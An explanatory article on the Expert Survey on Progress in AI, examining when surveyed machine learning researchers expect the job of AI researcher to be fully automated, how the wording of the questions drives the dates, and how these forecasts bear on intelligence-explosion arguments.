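# AI researcher as the last job to be automated in surveys of AI experts

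## What did the surveys ask, and when did AI researchers expect their own job to be automated?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a recurring survey of machine learning researchers. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs it with outside collaborators. They ask researchers who have recently published at the leading machine learning venues when machines will be able to do various tasks and jobs, and how advanced AI might turn out for humanity. Published results exist for the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds. Katja Grace has led the survey from the start. She writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 note on methodology, that the paper on the 2016 round was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

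The survey team asked when machines would be able to take over four jobs completely: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. AI researcher came last of the four in all three rounds, and in 2016 it came last by decades. The result is memorable because the respondents were forecasting the end of their own profession, and because a well-known argument for very fast AI progress starts from the automation of that profession. But when respondents had the chance to name their own job as the last of all to be automated, most named something else, so the data do not support the common claim that AI researchers expect their job to go last.

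### Who answered

For the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) went to a random half of the authors from the same two conferences, because another survey team contacted the other half. For the much larger *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal and, after a small pilot, offered everyone $50 to take part.

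| Round | Authors contacted | Responses | Response rate | Answers on full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 97 |
| 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% | 202 |
| 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% | 774 |

To keep the survey short, the team gave most questions to a random subset of respondents, and only a minority got the questions about jobs. Roughly 774 of the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey answered about AI researchers as an occupation, compared with around a hundred respondents in 2016.

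A 15% response rate is not unusual for a mass mailing to specialists. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the main paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, cites an earlier analysis that would predict about 10% for a mailing of this size. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so people with strong views on automation had little reason to respond at a higher rate. The team also compared public information on samples of respondents and non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the usual rate. The sample therefore leans toward academics and less-cited researchers. Most of these traits showed no significant link with forecasts of general human-level AI, but the paper does not report the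 same check for the AI researcher question.

### What the questions said

In AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire, an occupation becomes "fully automatable" when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more ...". Respondents had to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as eligibility for a jury, and were instructed to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

The words "unaided" and "more cheaply" in that definition make the date later. "Unaided" rules out a laboratory where AI writes most of the code but people still decide which experiments to run. "More cheaply" rules out a system that can do the work but costs more than a salary. The instruction about adoption makes the date earlier. A forecast could be right even if hospitals went on employing surgeons for decades after the date, so these are not forecasts of unemployment.

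The questions then came in a fixed order. Respondents first saw a grid with four rows, for truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. The rows gave only job titles and didn't describe what an AI researcher does or how good a researcher the machine would have to match. Next, respondents typed in an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to become fully automatable, and also estimated when that would happen. After that, they were asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which every occupation is fully automatable.

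The survey asked other respondents directly about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) instead of the jobs. It defines HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents expected HLMI much earlier than full automation of labor, even though it sounds at least as demanding.

The team randomly assigned each respondent to one of two framings. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents gave the number of years until an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. In the fixed-years framing, they gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years.

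### The answers in 2016

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the median answers for every job under both framings. The three left-hand columns of figures come from half of the respondents, and the three right-hand columns come from the other half.

| | Years until 10% chance | Years until 50% chance | Years until 90% chance | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
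|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 5 | 13.5 | 20 | 30% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 30 | 50 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| **AI researcher** | **25** | **50** | **100** | **0%** | **1%** | **10%** |
| Write-in job | 50 | 100 | 200 | 0% | 0% | 3.5% |
| All occupations (full automation of labor) | 50 | 90 | 200 | 0% | 0.01% | 3% |

In the left-hand columns, the typical respondent gave machines an even chance of replacing AI researchers by 2066, two decades after surgeons and about four decades after truck drivers. In the right-hand columns, the chance by that same year was only 10%, and the median chance within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026, was zero. Both halves of the table put AI researcher last of the four named jobs, well after surgeon.

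The bottom rows give a median of 90 years for full automation of labor and 100 years for the write-in job. These medians are inconsistent, because the write-in job must be automatable by the time all occupations are. The 2017 paper gives 100 years for full automation, which removes the inconsistency.

Medians are only one way to boil such answers down. The dates that usually reach the newspapers come from what the survey team calls the aggregate forecast, which works differently. Each respondent supplies three points, pairing a year with a probability. The team fits a smooth curve to those points (the cumulative form of a gamma distribution), so that each person i has a curve F_i(t) giving the chance that the event has happened by time t. It then averages the curves of all n respondents:

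F(t) = (F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_n(t)) / n

The aggregate date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. Respondents who expect a very long wait strongly affect this date. If 40% of respondents see practically no chance of an event in the next century, the other 60% must be 83% sure of it, on average, for the combined curve to reach 50% by then. An aggregate date can therefore fall long after the median respondent's own date, as it does for AI researcher. Part of that gap arises because the aggregate pools both framings.

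For the 2016 survey, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported aggregate automation dates of 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail work and 2053 for surgeons. They give no single figure for AI researchers, but they do give figures by where respondents studied as undergraduates. Those who had studied in Europe put the automation of AI researchers 80 years away, compared with 109 years for Asia and 124 for North America. The same three groups put surgeons between 31 and 46 years away. Even respondents who had studied in Europe, who gave the earliest date for AI researchers, put them 34 years after surgeons, so the late date did not come from one region alone.

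The Asian group's aggregate forecast was 109 years until the job of AI researcher is automated, but 104 years until all occupations, including AI research, are automated. These forecasts are inconsistent, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact numbers.

### Last of four, not last of all

The answers to the write-in question contradict the popular claim that AI experts expect AI researcher to be the last job automated. In 2016, respondents gave an even chance that the late job they named themselves would be automated within 100 years, twice as long as for AI researcher. The wording allowed them to name AI researcher again, but if most had done so, the two rows in the table would be similar.

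The comparison is a little skewed, because each respondent dated the hardest job to automate that they could think of, which made a late date likely for the write-in row. That row combines many occupations, and the 100 years is not a measured date for any one of them. It does show that the typical respondent could think of a job that would take longer to automate than their own.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues sorted the written answers from 2023 into the job families of O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. "Computer and Mathematical" had the most answers, with 91, followed by "Life, Physical, and Social Science" with 77, "Healthcare Practitioners and Technical" with 56, management with 49, and arts, entertainment, sports and media with 39.

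AI researchers belong in the computer and mathematical family, along with programmers and statisticians. Even if all 91 people who named a job in that family had meant AI researcher, a clear majority of the answers, 221, would still be in the other four families on the list.

The popular version still has some support. The top two families are technical and scientific work, so many respondents seem to think that something like research will be among the last jobs to be automated. They had also just filled in a row for AI researcher, which may have made them think of research jobs or led some to look for an example the survey had not already used.

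The published charts probably contribute to the misreading. The paper's main chart of 2023 forecasts covers 39 tasks, the four named jobs, HLMI and full automation of labor, but not the write-in job. Only full automation of labor comes after AI researcher, so a reader who sees just the chart could easily conclude that AI researcher was the last job.

### What changed in 2022 and 2023

That chart is also the best published guide to the current estimate of when the job of AI researcher will be automated. It plots the year by which respondents gave this a 50% chance, which falls between the equivalent years for HLMI (2047) and full automation of labor (2116), but the paper doesn't print the exact year. The responses are public, and *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduces open-source code by Tom Adamczewski that anyone can run on them.

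The direction in which the forecasts moved is clearer than the dates themselves. Respondents in the two later rounds gave later dates than those in 2016 for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, but earlier dates for AI researchers. AI researcher still came last, but by a smaller margin.

Most of the evidence on how fast the forecast moved covers the change from 2022 to 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared the two rounds for respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing, using trimmed means, which are averages that leave out the most extreme answers at each end. Some precaution like this is necessary because a few people answered "never", which the team recorded in 2023 as 100 million years.

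| 50% date, 2022 to 2023 | Years earlier in 2023 | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| **AI researcher** | **21.8** | **8.6 to 35.1** |
| Write-in job | 31.7 | 4.5 to 59.0 |
| Full automation of labor | 37.5 | 13.1 to 62.0 |

The forecast for AI researcher fell by about 22 years in a little over one year, by far the largest drop among the four named jobs. The interval is wide, so the true drop could be as small as nine years or as large as 35. Respondents seem to have shortened their longer forecasts in general, rather than suddenly changing their minds about AI research in particular. Forecasts fell more for events that were further away to begin with, and those for the write-in job and full automation of labor fell by more than the AI researcher forecast did.

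The conferences added in 2023 do not explain the 22-year difference between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Within the 2023 sample, authors from the two original conferences and authors from only the added ones gave forecasts for AI researcher that differed by less than half a year. A more likely cause is the launch of ChatGPT and the widespread public argument about AI between the two surveys, though the 2023 survey can't test that.

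The question may also have been awkward to answer. The fixed-probabilities version was the most skipped question in the 2023 survey. Of the people who saw it, 90.3% answered, compared with an average of 96% for comparable questions. That is still a high rate, and answers from the remaining tenth could not have moved AI researcher out of last place among the four jobs.

A fourth round took place in 2024. In July 2025 Grace said in a forum thread, AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), that the results should be out soon, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described them as forthcoming three months later. A review of the field from early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. There appears to be no published 2024 figure for AI researcher, so the newest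 available answers date from October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT came out.

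## How much of the result comes from the way the questions were asked?

The wording of the questions explains much of why the date is so late, but probably not why AI researcher comes after the other three jobs. The survey team partly tested this by randomly assigning respondents different wordings. Because the groups come from one population, a large and repeated difference between their answers almost certainly comes from the wording.

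### Asking for a year or for a probability

Based on the median answers in 2016, the chance that AI researchers would be fully automatable by 2066 was 50% in the fixed-probabilities group and only 10% in the fixed-years group. Both groups were estimating points on the same probability curve, so their answers should roughly agree.

In 2016, respondents who had to give a probability made later forecasts than those who had to give a number of years. This was true for every job, for all occupations together and for HLMI. AI Impacts had found the same effect in most of its earlier trials on Mechanical Turk, a site where members of the public do small online jobs for pay. In 2023, the fixed-probabilities group forecast an even chance of HLMI after 17 years, while the fixed-years group forecast it after 34.

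*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives an example from the 2023 answers about retail salespeople. People who were asked for a probability gave a median 50% chance of automation by 2043. Among people who were asked for a year, about 85% said the chance would reach 50% in 2043 or earlier.

It is not clear which version is more accurate. In their paper on the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues say that forecasting researchers had already documented the difference but had no clear guidance on this, so the team gave both versions equal weight. One possible reason for the difference is that asking for a year assumes the event will happen, while someone giving chances for the next 50 years can write zero. The survey can't confirm this explanation.

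The way the question was asked matters more for AI researcher than for the other three jobs. In the fixed-years group, the median answers for truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon all reach 50% within the 50 years the question covers. For AI researcher they reach only 10%, so any later date has to be extrapolated. A gamma curve (the type the team fits to each person's answers) that passes close to the median answers of 0%, 1% and 10% doesn't reach 50% until about 120 years out. The 2016 answers are therefore compatible with a wait of 50 years or of 120, and the second number depends heavily on the shape of the curve, which respondents weren't shown.

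### Asking about tasks or about occupations

The gap between HLMI and full automation of labor is larger still. These are the aggregate forecasts from the three rounds, as Grace and colleagues report them:

| Round | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | All occupations, 10% chance | All occupations, 50% chance | Gap between the 50% dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years |
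| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

The two sets of dates seem incompatible. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, there should be little or nothing left in any occupation, including AI research, that people do better. Yet in 2016 the median forecast gave machines an even chance of doing "every task" within 40 years and the work of an "AI researcher" within 50.

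Different random groups answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But random groups of this size should give similar answers to similar questions, and a gap of about 70 years or more in three rounds is too large and too consistent to be chance.

In the 2023 chart, surgeon comes after HLMI, as AI researcher does, so respondents dated the automation of surgeons later than the automation of every task, including surgery. Something about the occupation questions seems to push dates later in general, and it probably affects the AI researcher date too.

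Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they point to two differences between the questionnaires. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", and only the occupations group worked through a list of specific jobs first.

The instruction about disruption can't explain much of the gap. In 2023 the median chance of HLMI within 20 years was 30%, while the median chance of full automation of labor within 20 years was 2%. If fear of disruption explained the whole gap, respondents would have to think that a major disruption to science within 20 years was at least 93% likely. The 2016 medians were 10% and 0.01%, so respondents that year would have to have thought it 99.9% likely. Comparing medians from different groups is rough, but no reasonable correction would make this explanation plausible.

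The list of jobs is a more likely explanation for the late dates given for full automation of labor. Just before respondents answered that question, they had named a job they expected to be automated especially late and estimated when that would happen. To be consistent, they then had to give a date at least as late for all occupations. This can't explain the late date for AI researcher, which came earlier in the questionnaire, in the grid with the other three jobs. But the grid may have had its own effect. A person who has just given truck drivers ten years may feel that a much harder job will take several times as long, whereas someone who answers a single question about "every task" has nothing to compare it with. The team didn't ask anyone about AI researchers in isolation, so this remains a guess.

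In the January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues add two possible explanations from their experience of testing the questions. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may have forecast when employers would replace people, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. Neither explanation fits AI researcher well, because the job involves little physical work, and a respondent who was thinking about adoption would have at least as much reason to predict a late date for surgeons, given licensing and nervous patients.

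The survey also approached the subject a third way, by asking researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If an area had covered a quarter of the distance in a researcher's five years there, the projection would be 20 years from when the researcher started. Grace and colleagues report that the median projection in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for full automation of labor. The projections assume a constant pace, and human-level performance in one area is much less than the automation of a job, but the occupation questions still gave a much later date than the other two methods.

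In the 2016 forecasts from people who had studied in Asia, AI researcher was automated later than all occupations, which include AI researcher. Either some people gave impossible pairs of answers, or the fitted curves distorted what they said, or slightly different sets of people answered the two questions. Both forecasts come from the same branch of the survey, so differences between the branches' respondents can't explain the result. Averaging alone can't explain it either, because if every person's curve for AI researcher were at least as high as their curve for all occupations, the average curve would be too.

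### What the averaging adds

Very long forecasts also made the aggregate date for full automation of labor later. In 2016 the aggregate date was 122 years away, while the median answer was 90 to 100 years. Some of that difference comes from the question framings, since the medians are from the fixed-probabilities group alone and the aggregate includes both groups.

Adamczewski checked how much each step of the calculation matters. He found an obvious flaw in the curve fitting. A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters and each respondent supplies three points, so the curve often misses one of them. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. But when he replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points, the aggregate dates barely changed. Most of the original fits were acceptable, and the bad ones had little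 combined effect.

The choice of mean or median and the choice of question both matter far more. Adamczewski's figures for 2023 show how much the results can differ. The last row is his preferred version, which gives equal weight to the answers about tasks and occupations.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean of the curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
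| All occupations only, mean of the curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median of the curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun gives 2110 for all occupations where the published paper has 2116.)

The year 2843 results from disagreement among respondents. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents who put the chance of full automation of labor near zero and another who put it near 100%. The mean is therefore close to few respondents' answers. It also rises very slowly at later dates, because the sceptics' low probabilities keep it down for centuries. He found the same general pattern when he plotted AI researcher, with the mean giving earlier dates than the median for low probabilities and later dates for high ones. He is very unsure that the median is the better choice.

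These decisions also affect which number people hear. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 results. Seven gave a date for HLMI or full automation of labor, and six of those gave only the HLMI date. Someone who reads "human-level AI by 2047" in one place and the late date for AI researchers in another is comparing answers from two groups who were asked different questions.

### Why AI researcher in particular?

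This explains why the dates for occupations are late, but not why the date for AI researcher is later than the date for surgeon. One obvious possible explanation is the short list of occupations. AI researcher was the only research job on it, so its last place may just mean that respondents expected research jobs in general to be automated last.

The 2023 forecasts for individual tasks give some support to this. Respondents gave AI an even chance of replicating a machine learning study within 12 years, and of carrying out a study and writing a paper good enough for a leading conference within 19 years. They gave 22 years for routinely proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals and 27 for solving a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In 2016, publishable mathematics had the latest date of all 32 tasks, at about 43 years. If the grid had included a row for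 "mathematician", AI researcher might well not have come last.

The same forecasts show how much the result depends on the word "fully". The chart of 2023 results places full automation of AI researchers later than AI solving the open problems in mathematics, so more than 27 years away, but respondents expected AI to write a good machine learning paper in 19 years. Both forecasts can be right because the paper-writing task is narrower. A person supplies the research question in a sentence, and the task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could build such a system within a year, even if the system is neither cheaper nor better than a researcher. For the occupation to be fully automatable, machines would also have to choose the questions, notice when a project is failing and do everything else researchers do, all at a lower cost.

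The last part of a job may take as long to automate as everything before it. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They asked when AI systems would be able to do a given share of the tasks that people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical person. The median answers for a 50% chance were 10 years for half of all tasks, 25 years for 90% and 50 years for 99%. The number of respondents whose answer meant "never" rose from six for 90% of tasks to 15 for 99%.

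These figures cover the whole economy, so they don't show that the last few percent of tasks are especially hard to automate in AI research. Some respondents also came from a conference on human-level AI, whose attendees gave earlier dates than the rest. Still, if automating 99% of tasks takes 50 years, a much later date for 100% is unsurprising, and a question about 90% of an AI researcher's work would probably have produced a much earlier answer. But "fully" also applied to surgeons and truck drivers, so it can explain the order of the jobs only if respondents thought research has more of these hard remaining tasks than surgery does.

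AI researchers may expect their own job to be automated last because they think too highly of their profession. The survey can't test this, since no outsiders rated the same four jobs. A fair test would ask surgeons and truck drivers the same questions and check whether each group also puts its own job last.

The limited evidence on whether respondents overrate work like their own is mixed. Computer and mathematical jobs were the most common family among the 2023 write-in answers, as one would expect if they do. But the typical respondent in 2016 gave the write-in job a later date than AI researcher, and people who overrated their own work would presumably have put AI researcher last. The median projection of 19 years to human-level performance in respondents' own areas doesn't look defensive either.

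AI experts may also be more cautious than other people about how soon any job will be automated. Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh in which experts expected many occupations to be at risk over the next two decades, but fewer than non-experts did. Walsh's two expert groups gave median dates of 2061 and 2065 for HLMI, while readers of an online article about a poker-playing AI gave 2039. Researchers could also place their own job too late in the order without any vanity. They know every tedious and difficult part of their own work but know surgery mostly from the outside, so surgery may look simpler to them than it is.

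### The critics and the reply

*AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 round, points out the inconsistencies in a section titled "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". Other critics object that too few people responded, that many skipped questions or dropped out, and that people who worry about AI were more likely to take part. A more basic objection is that AI experts have no valid technical basis for such forecasts.

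Katja Grace answered these points in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025. She writes that some results rest on few answers because questions were assigned at random, and that people have mistaken this for respondents skipping questions. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end of the survey. She compares the 15% response rate with the 4% that another team got in a similar but larger survey of AI researchers. On forecasting without a proven model, she argues that guessing is unavoidable, because a government deciding whether to hurry or restrict a technology is already relying on some view of the future. She adds that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

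The reply deals well with the objections about who took part. Most of them concerned the survey's questions on human extinction, where a surplus of worried respondents could greatly affect the results. It is much harder to see how such a surplus would produce a late date for automating the job of AI researcher.

The wording problem would remain even with a perfect sample, and Grace largely agrees with the critics about it. She lists "Experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable" first among the survey's real limitations and says that readers should treat the forecasts as rough estimates. In the paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, Grace and colleagues accept that if small changes in wording move the answers this much, even the average answer to any one question may not be an accurate guide.

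### What stays the same when the wording changes

Respondents expected AI researcher to be automated after surgeon in both framings of the 2016 survey, in all three regions with separate figures and in every later round. Surgeon always comes well after truck driver and retail salesperson. The order of those two is less consistent, since truck driver came first in the 2016 medians but retail salesperson is slightly earlier in the 2023 chart.

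The dates are less stable than the order. In the 2016 round alone, the time until an even chance of automating AI researchers was 50 years by the median answer in the fixed-probabilities group, and 124 years by the aggregate for people who had studied in North America. The order also had an easier test than the dates, because the team varied how people expressed their forecasts but showed everyone who got the occupation questions the same four job titles and the same strict definition of "fully automatable".

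## Does a late date for AI researchers contradict the argument that AI will speed up its own development?

A late date for AI researchers doesn't rule out an early speed-up, because AI could make research much faster well before it can do the whole job unaided. In 2016, however, the median answers put the automation of all jobs 40 years after the automation of AI researchers. That gap is harder to reconcile with the argument, because a fast loop of AI improving AI should make it much shorter.

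### From Good's machine to automated AI research

The mathematician I. J. Good published the classic version of the argument in 1966. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good's argument assumes the process repeats, with each system building a successor that is better at AI research. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term broadly to include cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon dwindle.

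Good's machine already beats people at all intellectual work, so his argument doesn't depend on which jobs machines take over first. The current version does:

1. AI systems take over a growing share of AI research, earlier than most other work.
2. Companies can run huge numbers of copies, so the research workforce grows enormously.
3. That workforce builds better and cheaper AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again.
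4. The resulting systems are good enough to automate other work soon afterwards.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out the first three steps. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress happening in months or less. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands the leading companies employ.

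They are less sure of the fourth step, because new technologies also need physical experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is more confident. "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research," he writes in *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects the resulting systems to solve robotics and transform other fields within years.

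### Where the forecasts clash with the argument

Respondents disagreed with this version of the argument about both order and speed. They expected AI researchers to be the last of the four named jobs to be automated, and they expected the remaining occupations to be automated only long after that.

Suppose automating AI research sped up progress toward automating other jobs tenfold. Work that would have taken 40 years at the old pace would then take four. For the gap between automating AI research and automating the last jobs to remain 40 years, those jobs would have to be 400 years away at the old pace. A respondent who gave the median dates either didn't expect a speed-up of that size or thought some jobs were extraordinarily hard to automate.

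The second possibility is conceivable, because a single job that is hard to automate is enough to delay full automation of labor. That job might require physical skills that improve slowly even when AI research advances quickly. But the survey asked about feasibility, so the years needed to build robots and install them across the economy shouldn't count toward the delay.

### What respondents thought of the loop

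The survey team also asked respondents how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct". In the version they rated, AI systems doing "nearly all research and development" would speed up technology in general and AI in particular, and within five years this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster.

| Rating | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
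| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |

The 2023 figures come from AI Impacts' write-up of the 2023 survey, and the other figures come from its write-up of the 2022 survey. A chart in the journal paper by Grace and colleagues appears to have reversed labels, with "quite likely" next to 0–20%.

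In 2023, 29% of the 299 people who answered called the argument likely or quite likely, and 47% called it unlikely or quite unlikely. Support was 33% in 2022, but a four-point drop in a sample this small could easily be chance. Over the same period, the forecast date for automating AI researchers moved about 22 years earlier. Respondents apparently came to expect automated researchers much sooner without becoming more convinced that an intelligence explosion would follow.

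Respondents also estimated what would happen after HLMI. In all three rounds, they gave a median 20% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten, within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty years. In 2023, they gave a median 10% chance that there would be machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty.

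These questions are about the period after HLMI, when machines surpass people at everything, including AI research, so the answers don't directly show what respondents expected from automated AI research alone. They do suggest considerable doubt that progress would accelerate quickly. The typical respondent gave only a 20% chance of a dramatic speed-up within two years of HLMI, which is consistent with expecting a slow response to the automation of one profession. The 80% chance within thirty years is harder to reconcile with a 40-year gap, unless the speed-up depends on machines that can do much more than AI research.

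The questions were also about technology in general. A respondent could believe that AI research will become ten times faster while drug trials and building power stations take as long as they do now. The overall percentages don't show whether the people who found the argument likely also expected a long gap between the automation of AI researchers and the automation of the last job.

### A speed-up before full automation

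The statement required AI to do "nearly all" research and development, while the occupation question was about the whole job. AI could do nearly all of the work long before it could do the whole job, and research could speed up a great deal in the meantime.

Imagine a project that takes a team 100 days. AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work instantly, and the other ten days' worth continues at the old pace. The team now finishes in ten days, ten times faster than before, although the job of AI researcher is still not fully automatable. In general, if a share *f* of the work becomes instant and the rest keeps its pace, the speed-up is 1/(1 − *f*):

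| Share of the work that becomes instant | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 70% | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The automated share of a project has to be measured by time. AI could write all of a laboratory's code and barely speed up its research if the staff spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Automated work also takes some time, and people need time to check it.

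The formula is too pessimistic in another respect, because it assumes that extra work on one task can never make up for less work on another. Tadepalli (2026) relaxes this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In his model, automating a share *f* of tasks, with unlimited computing power for the AI workers, can multiply research output by at most 1/(1 − *f*) raised to the power 1/(1 − σ), where σ measures how well tasks substitute for one another. If σ is zero, this is the simple formula. With his estimate of 0.61, the limit is almost six times the original output when half of the tasks are automated, and more than 300 times when 90% are. AI progress would rise by less than research output if ideas become harder to find.

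In Tadepalli's model, an explosion can happen even though AI never does every research task. AI must learn new tasks fast enough that the remaining human tasks don't become a bottleneck, and its efficiency must improve fast enough for a fixed stock of computers to cover the growing number of tasks. Tadepalli estimates a return for each kind of improvement, and both returns must be above 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for learning new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, but both ranges extend well below 1. When he ran simulations across the uncertainty in his inputs, an explosion occurred in 49% of them. He doesn't offer this as a precise probability, and the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. It still shows that the argument can work without full automation, which earlier analyses, such as Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's in 2025, assumed.

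A late date for automating the whole job is compatible with an early speed-up. But the 40-year gap is still a problem, because if research is already going ten times faster when 90% of the work is automated, the last 10% should be automated sooner too, and so should other jobs. Aschenbrenner accepts that the last 10% may be particularly hard to automate, but expects this to cause only a couple of years' delay.

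### Would more researchers help that much?

Many critics of the argument doubt that a huge research workforce would produce a similarly huge increase in progress. The survey has some relevant data. Respondents had to imagine that one input to AI research had been much smaller over the past decade, and to estimate how much progress in AI would have been lost. AI Impacts published the 2016 medians, and the 2022 medians appeared with the rest of that round:

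| Change over the past decade | Progress lost, 2016 | Progress lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 25% |
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 60% |
| Half as much effort on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |

Researcher effort had the smallest effect in both rounds, about half that of cheaper hardware. This is roughly what we would expect if computing power, rather than a shortage of researchers, were the main limit on progress.

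The answers allow a rough estimate of how much automated research could speed up progress, assuming that progress is proportional to researcher effort raised to a fixed power *e*. If half the effort produces 70% of the progress, then 0.5^*e* = 0.7 and *e* is about 0.51. If it produces 75%, *e* is about 0.42. Ten times the effort would give between 2.6 and 3.3 times the progress, and a tenfold speed-up would take roughly 90 to 260 times the effort.

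This is an illustration, not a forecast by the respondents. They were asked about having half as many researchers, and the same power may not apply to ten times as many. Only 71 people answered the 2016 question, which didn't define "progress". It also specified researchers "of the same quality", while the argument relies on AI researchers getting better as well as more numerous. Grace and colleagues suspect that some people misunderstood the input questions in their later data, because unusually many answers were 0% or 100%.

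Even taken at face value, the numbers weaken the argument less than they seem to. Replacing thousands of researchers with millions of AI researchers would be about a thousandfold increase, which on the same assumption gives 18 to 35 times the progress. Aschenbrenner's scenario requires only a tenfold speedup, which he expects from a million times more research effort. That corresponds to a power of about 0.17, considerably lower than survey respondents' answers implied.

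Estimates from historical data are higher still. Chan and colleagues average the results of an earlier study of three areas of AI research and get a power of 1.40, so ten times the effort would initially give about 25 times the pace. These estimates are higher than the survey's partly because they cover only software, while respondents were thinking about AI progress as a whole, including gains from better hardware. The historical figure may also be too high. Computing power grew at the same time as the number of researchers, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers.

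A one-off increase in pace isn't enough for an explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Chan and colleagues summarise the balance between faster research and this rising difficulty in a number called *r*, the returns to research effort. After full automation, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and gradually slows if it is below 1. The central estimates for the three areas lie between 1.2 and 1.9, though the uncertainty ranges for two of them include values below 1. If *r* stayed at the central values and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

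Computing power is the most likely obstacle to AI speeding up its own development. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) treat AI research as a combination of thinking and computing. How much computing power limits progress depends on how poorly one substitutes for the other. If researchers need experiments to learn anything, millions of extra researchers will mostly wait for computing power. Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody has shown whether experiments must grow this way. Small experiments have often predicted the results of large ones, but some improvements have little effect until the scale is large.

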